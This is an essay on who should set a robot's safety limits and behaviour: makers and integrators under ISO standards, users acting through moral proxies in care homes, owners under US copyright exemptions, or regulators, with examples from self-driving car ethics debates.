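The rule has a useful property. Anyone with access to one of the limits can slow the robot down, and no one can speed it up beyond what the others allow. Nobody has to decide whether the worker outranks the integrator. (The rule assumes that slower is safer, which is usually but not always true.)

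Other makers have similar barriers. The contents of Epson's *Robot Controller Safety Function Manual* list a separate safety board with its own password and a way to restore saved settings. Some controllers also display a checksum, a short code calculated from the safety settings. The code changes when a setting does, so an inspector can check for changes by comparing it with the one in the risk assessment. SafeWork NSW also suggests logging attempts to gain access.

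Universal Robots' *Unlock Safety Settings* lists the default password for the safety menu, so an integrator who never changes it leaves the menu open to anyone who reads the manual.

The manuals also reveal some gaps between a setting and the protection that a user might expect from it.

- **Presets:** Standard Bots describes its default of 0.75 m/s as safe for most collaborative settings, but tells customers to carry out a full assessment anyway. The formula supports that caution. For a bump to the chest, 0.75 m/s is within the limit only if the robot's effective mass is below about 6.5 kg.
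- **Payload:** The RO1 needs to know the weight it is carrying in order to detect collisions properly. The person who programs the task can enter that weight as one of its steps, so a worker's typing error can weaken a safety feature from outside the locked menu.
- **Safety planes:** These are invisible walls that a robot's tool shouldn't cross. In Universal Robots' *Safety Planes*, the company warns that they restrict only the tool and the elbow, and that other parts of the arm may still cross them. A user can also switch off the restriction on the elbow.
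- **Stopping:** The RO1's wired emergency stop takes up to 0.6 seconds to work, but the stop button on a tablet or browser can take 1.6 seconds or more, depending on the network. An arm that kept moving at 0.75 m/s would travel 1.2 meters in that time.

The case for layered control still holds despite these gaps, because a trained integrator can read the warnings and allow for them. But a worker who sees a colored plane on the screen and assumes the whole arm will stay behind it may get hurt.

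### The same layers for spoken instructions

When two speed limits conflict, a robot can follow the lower one, but many instructions can't be ranked this way. If a care home tells its robot to leave the medicine cabinet shut and a resident asks it to fetch some pills, someone has to decide whose instruction counts.

Companies that make language models have published rules on who can change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody but OpenAI can override them. System rules, also from OpenAI, come next, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then those of the user. Guidelines come last and are defaults that developers and users can change.

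Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behavior within them, and users can adjust it further within what the business allows. Anthropic asks Claude to scrutinize requests to unlock a behavior more than requests to be more careful, which resembles the rule that anyone may tighten a robot's settings. A business may restrict what Claude does for its users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

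This last rule would suit a care home. The home could forbid its robot to hand out medicine, and a resident could ask the robot to knock before entering. But the home could not tell the robot to ignore a resident who was calling for help. The lowest-limit rule lacks this protection because it puts no limit on how much the operator can restrict the robot.

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) proposed a related scheme for language models that adapt to each user. Governments would set restrictions for every model, the company providing a model could add its own restrictions or requirements, and users could tailor the model within those limits. The scheme was meant to keep the benefits of a model that suits its user while limiting harms such as dependence, loss of privacy and the reinforcement of prejudice. Because governments would set the outermost limits,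 it combines the second position with the fourth.

A language model follows a ranking of instructions because its developer trained it to, and a cleverly worded request may still get past the ranking, though it could not get past a speed limiter. Engineers can assign a performance level to a protective stop, but not to the model's obedience. A robot that takes spoken instructions would therefore need both a ranking to settle whose wishes it follows and separate limits on speed and force that hold even when the ranking fails.

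### Homes have no integrator

The arrangement works in a factory because someone there has the job of assessing the risks, which nobody does in a household. Few families would know how to estimate a robot's effective mass, and fewer would spend five hours testing it with a force gauge before using it.

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, service robots the public can access, and robots used in healthcare or to lift or transport people. A home robot can fall under several of these exclusions at once. The standard is written for workplaces where the people near the robot are adults doing their jobs.

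The contact limits don't transfer easily either. The Mainz researchers tested healthy adults, so their results can't show how much force is safe for a toddler or for a frail person of 85. The bakery's integrator could rule out contact with the face because a standing adult's face is well above the bench, but a toddler's face is at about the height of a kitchen counter. If contact with the face can't be ruled out, the table gives a limit of 0.14 m/s for a 10 kg robot, and moving a plate one meter would take about seven seconds.

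NEO's hands, by comparison, can reach 8 m/s. Even if the arm's effective mass were only 1 kg, the formula would limit its speed to about 1.8 m/s for contact with the chest and 0.26 m/s for the face. NEO's soft padding would raise these limits by making contact less stiff, and the robot needn't use its top speed near people. But the gap shows that safety near people depends heavily on a speed limit that somebody has to choose.

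ISO has a separate standard for robots outside industry, ISO 13482 (2014). It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. The maker is mainly responsible for the risk assessment and has to consider in advance who will use the robot and where. A draft revision extends the standard to service robots in general. This fills the gap in scope, but the maker assesses the risk without seeing the home where the robot will be used.

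A humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall over when an emergency stop cuts its power. Another ISO project, ISO 25785-1, addresses industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, so it won't by itself settle what a humanoid may do in a home. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

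Supporters of the second position could propose several replacements for the integrator. The maker could assess a few typical households and certify a range of settings for each, instead of a single profile. A trained installer could visit, as for a gas boiler, and set limits to suit the home's stairs, stove and residents. The robot could also set some limits itself. If it can weigh what it picks up, it can recalculate its speed limit and slow down with a heavy pan, so no one has to remember to change the setting.

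None of these substitutes would cover everything an owner might want. For example, a lower speed limit wouldn't be enough for the owner with arthritis who wants a robot to slice bread. Kirschner and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 sets contact limits only for blunt objects and requires users to avoid sharp contact in all cases. A certifier would have to find some other way to keep the blade from touching anyone. It could more easily approve a robot that doesn't handle a knife but puts the loaf into an enclosed slicer and takes out the slices.

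## The case for leaving choices to the user and owner

A certifier who approves the enclosed slicer but rejects the knife is deciding how much risk someone else may take with her own hands in her own kitchen. The owner with arthritis may have used bread knives for sixty years and may think a slight risk of a cut is worth taking. The moral argument for letting her decide is that when a machine determines how much risk a person runs, it should choose as she would. The property argument is that she should decide because she owns the robot.

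The moral argument applies to people the robot could physically harm, even if they don't own it, such as someone who rents a NEO or lives with a robot installed by a health service. A warehouse company that owns fifty robots can appeal to ownership but not to the moral argument, because a company can't be physically harmed.

### The defibrillator as a proxy

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors turn to a proxy, often a relative, to make decisions about her care. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the proxy to choose what the patient would choose if she could, so an ideal proxy passes on her wishes without adding his own opinion. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, the philosopher Jason Millar (2015) argues that some machines also act as proxies and should follow the same rule.

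His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane, a fictional patient whose story draws on real accounts, agrees to have one after a heart attack. Three years later, it delivers seven series of shocks during a meeting at work, and each shock feels like the kick of a horse. Her doctors tell her that the device performed perfectly and saved her life. If Jane, older and sicker, later decided that she didn't want anyone to restart her heart, the device would still try to do so unless it was turned off.

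The argument has four steps:

1. Some settings answer moral questions. Leaving the defibrillator on means trying to revive Jane, and switching it off means letting her die. Cardiology can't say which is better, because that depends on what she values.
2. A device that carries out such a setting acts for whoever chose it, as a human proxy would.
3. When the question is mainly about one competent person's life, that person should answer it.
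4. The device should therefore follow her answer. A doctor or engineer who decides for her is being paternalistic, even if she would have chosen the same thing.

In medicine, informed consent requires that a patient understand the decision, make it freely, have a reasonably full set of options and be able to change her mind later. Millar turns these conditions into requirements for engineers. Because a patient may change her mind, her defibrillator needs an off setting, and it shouldn't be so hard to reach that she gives up. Factory defaults are suspect because someone who never learned that a setting existed hasn't consented to it, so Millar would rather have users switch such functions on themselves.

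A patient might switch the device off by accident or in a moment of despair. Millar accepts safeguards against accidents but doubts that designers should protect competent people from their own deliberate choices. By this reasoning, a switch that requires the patient to confirm the next morning is easy to defend, but one that only a cardiologist can use is much harder to justify.

Gatekeepers can be slow to let users decide. *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* (Pullman and Hodgkinson) describes a patient who asked doctors to remove his defibrillator. It had saved his life at least twice, and they warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. They judged him competent, yet the ethics consultation lasted more than eight months. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (Dudzinski, Krishnamurthy and Ford, 2025) discusses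 a hospice patient who wanted his device switched off so that it wouldn't prolong his dying. The ethics consultants supported deactivation. Some people with diabetes have avoided gatekeepers by building insulin systems they adjust themselves.

A defibrillator is an unusually simple case because it works inside one person and the choice is nearly binary. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, extends the idea to robots and tries to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable delegation. Robots that look after older people are the natural test case because many of their settings also concern one person's body.

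### What an older person may tell a care robot

Sorell and Draper wrote *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014) for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion. The robot could fetch things, give reminders and register falls. Its intended users were older people who lived alone and were physically frail but mentally able.

Sorell and Draper name six values that such a robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (helping people do things for themselves), safety, privacy and contact with others. When these conflict, they normally put autonomy first, because an old person is still an adult. A 40-year-old who is forgetful or has lost mobility in an accident still gets to make decisions, so forgetfulness and limited mobility can't justify taking decisions away from someone who is 80.

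Under this ranking, everyday risks are fairly clearly the user's to take. Suppose a woman would rather get up without her walking frame and be bruised for a week than stay in her chair. Sorell and Draper would let her turn off the robot's reminders to use the frame, and perhaps turn them on again later. They accept that a fall that would be minor at 45 can be major at 90, but they still want a high threshold for overruling her, because too much caution about safety could undermine her autonomy entirely.

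One limit on user choice comes from a case in the robot ethics literature, in which a user tells a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. The robot should refuse, even if the user is competent to make that decision, because it normally couldn't tell whether he was. This reason is narrower than "safety comes first". It limits what a robot should do on a spoken order alone, but it wouldn't stop a person who knows the user from confirming a less drastic choice in advance.

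A competent adult may refuse medication, so she should be able to tell the robot to stop urging her to take it. Sorell and Draper suggest that sensors could alert the user to a missed dose instead of a remote carer, which leaves the decision with her. Her right to refuse doesn't extend to having the robot lie to her doctor, who might then raise the dose of a drug she isn't taking. Her claim to decide is also weaker if the medicine protects other people, as tuberculosis treatment does.

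Falls are the hardest of these cases. Sorell and Draper value privacy partly because it lets people discover their own limits without being watched, so a robot shouldn't normally report on its user. But they accept that it may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes.

In the project, 123 older people, relatives and paid carers in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom discussed Louis, an invented man who often falls, usually gets up by himself and won't let his robot alert anyone. Participants mostly ranked autonomy above other values, but in this case the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help if he stayed down. On this view, Louis might be allowed to choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited, but not to switch the alert off completely.

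Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes three ways to divide a decision between a person and a robot. In an "opt in" design, the robot acts only if the person tells it to; in an "opt out" design, it acts unless the person stops it; and in a "no way out" design, the person has no say. An opt-in alert would leave Louis on the floor if he were unconscious, while an alert with no way out would bring an ambulance even if he were only sitting comfortably on the carpet looking for his glasses.

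An opt-out alert fits Louis's situation best. After a fall, the robot could ask whether he wants help and wait, say, ten minutes. If he clearly says no, it leaves him alone and asks again later. If he doesn't answer or his answer makes no sense, it calls someone. This gives him more autonomy than most participants wanted, but it addresses their main worry. It also follows from the balcony case, because a silent man may have changed his mind since he chose the setting, and the robot can't detect that.

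### How free is the choice?

A user may agree to monitoring only because she would have to leave her home if she refused. One paid carer in the British discussions would have told Louis that fall alerts were the minimum condition for supporting him at home. The carers have a real interest in the alerts, since they will find him if he falls. But consent means less when the alternative is a care home. Formosa makes a similar point with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit, who makes choices all day but has little autonomy because he can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his ear.

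Sorell and Draper (2014) concluded that their ranking of values needed a practical procedure more than revision, and proposed an agreement between the user and whoever installs the robot. The user would learn beforehand what the robot can do and which functions she may refuse. A trial period would help, since few people can judge from a leaflet how they will feel about a robot watching them eat. Sorell and Draper generally expect carers to justify any veto they want over something the user does.

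A user who can turn off monitoring can also be pressured into doing so. A negligent carer might persuade a resident to turn off the monitoring that would have recorded the neglect. Short, clearly marked pauses would protect private conversations and make long gaps noticeable, although a carer could still do a lot of harm during a half-hour pause.

### Lin's objection and a possible reply

Millar applies the proxy argument to cars as well. In his example, Steve is in a self-driving car on a narrow mountain road when a child trips in front of a tunnel. The car can't stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill Steve. Millar argues that Steve should decide in advance what the car does, because his life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't.

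The philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) attacked adjustable ethics settings for self-driving cars in a Wired article called *Here's a Terrible Idea*. With such a setting, one driver might tell the car to value her own life above all others, and another might tell it to save as many people as possible. But Lin cites a survey in which 44 percent of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12 percent wanted the manufacturer to decide.

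Lin gives two reasons against letting drivers choose whom their car protects in a crash. First, the setting wouldn't necessarily protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit, since a victim could sue it for writing the option that made her a target and letting a customer select it. Lin imagines settings that save men over women or rich people over poor ones. A company that sold those couldn't escape blame by pointing out that the customer had picked one. Second, the setting would make the driver more responsible for the harm. Someone who swerves in a panic has hardly made a decision, but someone who chose months earlier to protect himself at a stranger's expense has planned the outcome. Lin compares this to the difference between manslaughter and murder.

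Millar could reply that someone still makes the choice when the menu is removed. If the car always protects its passenger, an engineer rather than Steve has planned the stranger's death, and has done so for every car the company sells. Millar could also reject the discriminatory settings without giving up his argument, because a driver who ranks two pedestrians by sex or wealth isn't deciding about his own life and so has no special claim to decide. As for liability, a court can divide damages between driver and maker whatever options the menu offers.

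The reply works against Lin's examples but exposes a weakness in the tunnel case, where the child's life is also at stake and she has no say in how Steve sets his car. One critic of the medical analogy suggested comparing the pair to two patients who need the same organ. No hospital would let one of the patients decide who gets it. Steve has a strong claim to choose the wall, since he would be sacrificing only himself, but a much weaker claim to choose to hit the child. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has also questioned whether such a machine is a proxy for its user at all, rather than for the people who design and regulate it.

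### Dementia, children and divided households

The proxy argument assumes one competent person whose wishes the machine can follow. Many homes don't contain one, or contain several.

Sorell and Draper limit their framework to people with nearly full mental abilities, so it doesn't cover most people with dementia. But a diagnosis alone is a poor reason to take away every control. Someone who can no longer judge whether the stove is safe may still know that she wants the robot out of her bedroom. It makes more sense to assess her ability to decide on each setting separately, and to bring in a human proxy only where she needs one.

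A proxy for a user with dementia has to choose between what she wanted before and what she seems to want now. A woman might tell her robot, while well, never to call an ambulance, then fall three years into dementia and shout for help. The robot should call, because people must be able to withdraw consent and an unwanted trip to the hospital is a smaller mistake than ignoring a plea. The choice is harder if she once agreed to an alarm on the front door and now angrily demands that the robot turn it off. If she has twice wandered into traffic, her earlier judgment probably deserves more weight than her present anger, but a person who knows her should make that decision, not a program that measures how loudly she objects.

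Parents usually act as proxies for their children, but their authority is limited. Millar recounts a Canadian case in which the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused routine surgery to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they believed it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia disagreed. The decision depended partly on whether the parents could separate their own interests from their son's, and the same doubt applies to a parent who sets a robot to keep a toddler in one room all afternoon. Parents can reasonably decide about sweets, bedtime and screens, but they shouldn't be able to make the robot hold a child down or ignore one who is crying for help. A teenager also has some claim to privacy, and a neighbor's child is under the authority of different parents.

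Two competent adults can present a worse problem, because a proxy can't serve opposite wishes. A woman with Parkinson's disease might want the robot to watch for falls at night, while her husband wants no camera in the bedroom. When speed limits conflict in a factory, the lowest one applies. The equivalent rule here would let the husband veto the camera, and his wife could then fall without the robot detecting it. Care-O-bot could recognize its user and give her orders more authority than a visitor's, but that doesn't help when spouses disagree.

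Some of these disputes disappear if the robot keeps separate settings for each person, so that it hands a cup slowly to one and quickly to the other. Others have a technical solution, such as a pressure mat beside the bed that detects a fall without filming anyone. If a dispute remains, it makes sense to ask whose loss would be greater and harder to reverse. An undetected broken hip is generally worse than a camera that switches on only after a thud. The husband might still disagree, and his objection would be reasonable if the video left the house.

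Secret surveillance calls for a firmer rule. The person who bought the robot usually controls the account, and a jealous partner could use that control to make the robot follow someone from room to room. No resident should be able to turn on secret surveillance of another adult, even if they paid for the robot.

### Sony and the dancing dogs

Owning a robot strengthens the owner's position against the maker, though it doesn't settle disputes between the people who live with it. An early test involved Aibo, a robot dog that Sony sold to households around 2000. Scientific American's *Teaching Robot Dogs New Tricks* describes how a hobbyist known as AiboPet broke the encryption on the dog's software and wrote programs that let Aibos dance, speak and obey wireless commands. He gave away the programs, which worked only with Sony's own hardware and software, and never published how he broke the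 encryption.

On October 26, 2001, Sony sent AiboPet a letter demanding that he remove all software based on its code. Sony cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. AiboPet complied at once but complained publicly, and thousands of owners joined a boycott. One canceled an order for memory sticks and decided not to buy a new Aibo as a Christmas present. By November 23, Sony had agreed to let AiboPet put most of the programs back on his website.

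Sony said it was protecting its copyright and never claimed that the dancing was dangerous. According to Techdirt's *Sony Changes Opinion On Aibohacks* (2002), it also worried that people would learn to defeat the protection on its memory sticks. Sony sold official Aibo programs for about $150 each and a package for customizing the dog for $500. In May 2002, Techdirt reported that Sony was releasing its own programming toolbox. A maker's lock may therefore protect revenue and have nothing to do with the safety of people near the robot, so there is good reason to ask makers what each lock is for.

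Some companies have let customers modify their robots. When hobbyists cracked Lego's Mindstorms robot kits, Lego let them continue as long as they kept its trademarks out of the names of their creations. Tiger Electronics sealed the processor of its Furby toy in resin to discourage tampering, but once someone got past the resin, its position was that customers could do as they liked with their own Furbies.

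The Aibo case is easy partly because Aibo was small and had no hands. Even so, The American Prospect reported that hobbyists could turn the dog into a surveillance camera. Unlike making it dance, this modification affects people other than the owner, such as guests who might want to know that it is filming them.

### What US law lets an owner change

The DMCA still bans breaking digital locks, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The current exemptions took effect on October 28, 2024 (Library of Congress, 2024). Most renewed earlier ones, according to the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office must consult.

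The exemptions distinguish between repairing a device and changing it. For devices designed mainly for consumers, which should include most home robots, owners may break a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Repair means restoring the device to its original or authorized specifications, so the owner of a home robot can break a lock to fix its wrist but probably not to teach it to slice bread. Owners of cars, boats and tractors may also break locks to make lawful modifications. A separate exemption lets people install other software on phones, smart televisions and voice assistants, but it is unclear whether a robot that takes spoken orders would count as a voice assistant.

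Businesses have less freedom to break locks for repairs. The 2024 proceeding considered an exemption for repairing commercial and industrial equipment, which the NTIA supported. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the final exemption covered only retail-level food preparation equipment. A café may break the lock on its ice-cream machine to repair it, but the exemption probably doesn't cover a bakery's robot arm that stacks boxes of cookies, because the arm doesn't prepare food.

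Researchers also got less than they asked for. They may break locks in good faith to look for security flaws, such as one that would let an intruder steer a robot, but the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI models. Someone who breaks a lock to test whether a robot's learned policy would hand bleach to a child therefore has less legal protection than someone looking for a weak password. This is bad for bystanders, who benefit when people outside the company can find its mistakes.

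All of these exemptions have two limits. First, they permit breaking a lock, but a separate ban on distributing tools for doing so still applies. An owner without technical skill may therefore be unable to use the exemption. Second, they cover only copyright, so an owner who legally gets past a lock and then removes the robot's speed limit is still subject to safety law and can still be sued by anyone the robot hits.

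The property argument is strongest for repair, because repair hardly conflicts with the case for setting behavior at the factory. An owner who replaces a worn joint is trying to restore the configuration the maker tested. Repairs can go wrong, and a badly calibrated force sensor, for example, can make a gentle robot rough. That risk is a reason for makers to publish calibration instructions and a self-test, but it doesn't justify reserving every repair for the maker.

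### When the maker is gone

Owners need more than repair if a robot's maker closes or loses interest in it. Sony stopped producing the original Aibo in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014, after which former Sony engineers kept some of the robot dogs working with parts from others. Newer robots can fail sooner because they depend on their makers' servers. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would soon stop working. Embodied later helped owners run replacement software on their own computers so that Moxie could keep talking to their children.

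The case for manufacturer control depends on a company that tests the robot, watches for accidents and sends out corrections. Once the company closes, nobody does this, and letting owners take over is the only alternative to throwing the robot away. But a strong robot with unpatched software and an internet connection could endanger a household for years.

A robot maker could keep the limits on speed and force in a separate controller and promise to release the rest of the software if it ever ended support. Owners could then keep the robot talking and fetching, and add new tasks, while the old limits still applied. A renter would still depend on the company, because the company could take the robot back.

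### Armed robots and other people's risk

Both arguments weaken when someone other than the chooser bears the risk. Weapons are the clearest example. In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They pledged not to weaponize their mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and explore technical features that might reduce the danger. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

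An owner who bolts a rifle to a robot dog can't appeal to Millar's argument, because the decision isn't mainly about her own life. Her property right also does little to justify the choice. Owning a car doesn't include a right to drive it into a crowd, and buying the robot gave her no claim over the people in front of it. Her consent, however free and informed, doesn't cover them.

The pledge is a weak means of enforcement because it is voluntary and binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had let another firm mount a rifle on one of its robot dogs at a trade show the year before. A maker also can't review the plans of someone who buys a used robot online. Technical locks might help, and Unitree already restricts programming on its cheaper models, but a software lock won't stop anyone from strapping a weapon to the robot's back.

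Most choices in a home fall somewhere between a minor risk to the user and a grave danger to others, and where a setting falls can depend on the surroundings. Suppose a woman lets her robot fry food while she naps, and this adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of a serious kitchen fire each year. If she lives alone in an isolated house, she bears nearly all the danger and has a good claim to accept it. In a block of forty flats, she is just as competent and still owns the robot, but thirty-nine other households share the danger without having agreed to it.

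## The case for settings fixed by public rule

All forty households could reason as the napping woman does. If they all let their robots fry food unattended, the chance of a serious fire somewhere in the building would rise from 1 in 2,000 a year to about 1 in 50. A household that stopped would lose the convenience and gain very little safety, because the other thirty-nine could still start a fire. Each household therefore has little reason to stop on its own, even if all forty would prefer that nobody did this.

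Supporters of the fourth position think some robot settings have this structure, and that legislators or regulators should fix them for everyone. Philosophers have developed the argument most fully for self-driving cars.

### Why drivers might want a rule that could sacrifice them

Lin argued against personal ethics settings, which let each owner choose whom a self-driving car protects in a crash. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller defended a mandatory setting, where the state makes that choice for every car. They argued that it is in each passenger's interest to accept a car that might sacrifice them, although most people writing on the subject had assumed that nobody would want one.

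Suppose Ana and Ben each own a car that can either minimize total harm or protect its owner. The table gives invented figures for each owner's yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per 100,000 owners.

| | Ben's car minimizes total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car minimizes total harm | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 4, Ben 1 |
| Ana's car protects Ana | Ana 1, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

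If Ben's car minimizes harm, Ana can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by setting her car to protect her. If Ben's car protects him, she can cut it from 4 to 3. Self-protection is therefore better for her whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. In this prisoner's dilemma, both choose self-protection and end up with a risk of 3, although each would have had a risk of 2 if both cars minimized harm.

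Each switch to self-protection lowers the owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. On a road with a million cars, those 2 units would be spread so thinly that nobody could notice the effect of one owner's choice. Owners who start with the harm-minimizing setting might not keep it either. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that on Gogoll and Müller's account, these owners will eventually switch too, once they realize that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. In one poll that Bracanović cites, 64 percent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

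Gogoll and Müller want the government to bind manufacturers directly through an industry standard, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They doubt that manufacturers would adopt it without the state, since companies worldwide would have to agree on a setting that their customers don't want.

The maxim leaves a lot for the government to decide. Gogoll and Müller don't settle whether age should affect how much a life counts, or whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. They also note that if cars avoid hitting vehicles with more people inside, a nervous driver could exploit the rule by paying others to ride along, though they think this is very unlikely.

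### When the dilemma exists

The argument depends on several assumptions, and changing the numbers shows how much each one matters.

This case for a public rule assumes that owners care mainly about themselves. Switching her car away from the harm-minimizing setting lowers Ana's risk by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so she will not switch if she gives his risk more than half the weight of her own.

The case for a rule against self-protection also requires that self-protection add more risk for other people than it removes for the owner. If each switch to self-protection raised the other person's risk by only half a unit, Ana and Ben would each have a risk of 1.5 if both switched. A rule against self-protection would then raise each person's risk to 2.

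Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory rule depends on owners endangering one another about equally. Someone who walks everywhere gains from the rule and gives up nothing, while the owner of a very heavy car may give up more than she gains. In that case the rule might still be fair to her, but Gogoll and Müller couldn't defend it as being in her interest.

Finally, the people involved must be unable to reach and enforce an agreement themselves. Strangers on a highway can't do this, so the state has to step in.

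A mandatory setting could also backfire by putting buyers off. In a study that Bracanović quotes, people tended to agree that everyone would be better off with cars that minimized casualties, but had an incentive to ride in cars that protected them no matter what. Suppose people who drive themselves face a risk of 6 on the scale used for Ana and Ben. If the rule led more than a quarter of buyers to keep driving themselves, the average risk would exceed 3, the level if everyone had bought selfish cars.

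Most settings on a household robot don't meet these assumptions. A robot that slices bread for its owner isn't competing with anyone else's robot. A couple who disagree about a camera in the bedroom each know what the other wants, can see what the other has chosen and presumably care about each other's safety. A fast robot endangers a courier at the door, who has no robot of his own, so a speed limit protects him without giving the owner anything in return. That limit is well justified by the ordinary principle that people shouldn't impose serious risks on others without their agreement, but not by the owner's own interest.

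Robots that share a space come closer to a real dilemma. In a care home where twenty residents each have a robot, each resident gets her tea sooner if her own robot hurries, but if all the robots hurry, residents with walking frames are in more danger. But the home can set one speed for the corridor, just as the owners of the forty flats can put a rule about frying into their leases. The argument supports a national rule mainly where the people affected are too numerous or too scattered to agree on a rule themselves, as they would be on city sidewalks.

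### The case for having no ethics settings

Bracanović thinks that both personal and mandatory ethics settings are wrong, and that cars should have neither, meaning no rule written in advance for choosing one human life over another. A commission appointed by the German transport ministry took a similar view in 2017, when it said that nobody may offset human lives against each other. The commission argued mostly from duties and rights. Bracanović adds arguments from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, because one would expect utilitarians to favor a car that minimizes harm.

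He argues against personal settings on the grounds that most owners would choose to save themselves, and that someone who does so uses other people merely as a means, in Kant's phrase. A pizza delivery driver agrees to be used by customers in return for wages, but no pedestrian has agreed to be run over so that a passenger can avoid hitting the back of a truck. Utilitarians would object that a selfish setting gives the owner's life extra weight and, if most people choose it, increases the number of deaths.

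Mandatory settings avoid the selfishness but take a life-or-death decision away from the person whose life is at stake. The German commission called this paternalistic. Mandatory settings also sacrifice some people to save a larger number, and Bracanović sees no moral difference between a driver who does this and a state that does it. He also doesn't think a referendum would help, because a majority can be wrong about this, just as it can about capital punishment.

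Bracanović argues that utilitarians are not bound to support the mandatory setting just because it saves the most lives, since they also have to count the fear it would create once people knew of it. Doctors who killed one healthy visitor and used his organs to save five patients would save a net four lives that day, but people would then be afraid to visit hospitals. The philosopher John Harris imagined a system of this kind, the survival lottery. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save them.

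The lottery is Bracanović's best example, because it would improve everyone's chances of survival and most people would still refuse to live under it. Gogoll and Müller therefore need to show more than that their rule lowers everyone's risk. But the comparison is imperfect. The doctors in the lottery need the victim's body, while a passenger whose car swerves into a pedestrian would have been just as safe if the pedestrian had not been there, so it is less clear that the passenger is using anyone. People also already walk beside cars that could kill them, so a rule that made this less likely might frighten them less than the lottery would.

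There is also the practical difficulty that a car without an ethics setting must still take some path. If it always brakes and stays in its lane, its engineers have decided that it will hit whoever is in the lane, even if swerving would have hurt someone else less badly. Bracanović's position is most convincing as a ban on ranking people by age, sex or number. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving partly avoids the problem by requiring cars to have an accident-avoidance system without fully regulating such dilemmas.

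A ban on ranking people would work well for preventing collisions with a home robot, because a slow robot can usually stop before it hits anyone. It would help less with caregiving. A robot that finds two people on the floor has to go to one of them first, and a robot that notices a missed pill either mentions it or keeps quiet. If nobody makes these decisions in advance, they will depend on whatever the robot happened to learn in training.

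### The same gamble, once and 100,000 times

Even people who agree about values may disagree about risk, depending on how many robots they are responsible for. This matters for what Johanna Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whom a machine acts for. It could act for a "low-level" agent, such as the user who would otherwise have made the decision, or a "high-level" agent, such as the designer or regulator who controls the behavior of many machines. Thoma shows that when the outcome is uncertain, the right choice can depend on which agent the machine acts for.

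Imagine a robot that leads an older woman through exercises for her knees. A gentle program is sure to give her 10 more days of comfortable walking this year. A harder program has an even chance of giving her 25 days or none. On average the harder program is better:

0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 0 = 12.5 days.

But she will do only one of them, and she may reasonably prefer 10 certain days to a gamble with an even chance of yielding nothing. Philosophers and economists call this preference risk aversion. Many people have it, and Thoma sees no general reason to call it irrational or immoral.

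Now suppose that a health service has to choose a program for 100,000 such users. The gentle one gives them 1,000,000 days in total. The harder one gives them 1,250,000 on average, and the total will hardly vary. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is 12.5 days for one user, but for the total it grows only with the square root of the number of users:

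12.5 × √100,000 ≈ 3,950 days.

The total will therefore be within about 8,000 days of 1,250,000 95 percent of the time. The harder program would do worse than the gentle one only if fewer than 40,000 of the 100,000 users benefited. The expected number is 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 160, so the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁸⁶⁸. A health service that chose the gentle program out of caution would give up about 250,000 good days to avoid an outcome that is almost impossible.

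A machine that acts for its user should be able to be as cautious as that user, while one that acts for a regulator should aim for the best average outcome. Thoma points out that the standard approach to designing artificial agents already aims for the best average outcome. Engineers who use it without thinking about the user are therefore already adopting the regulator's view.

The calculation leaves out who gets the days. Under the harder program, about 50,000 people get none, though each could have had 10. The regulator can tell them the policy was best on average, but that may not comfort a woman who would have refused the gamble.

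It also depends on each user's result being independent of the others. If the harder program works only when some untested assumption in the robots' shared software is true, then either all 100,000 users benefit or none do. The regulator then has the same even chance of achieving nothing as a single user, but has good reason to be cautious because far more is at stake. Such linked results are likely to be common among home robots, since thousands of them may run the same learned policy and make the same mistake.

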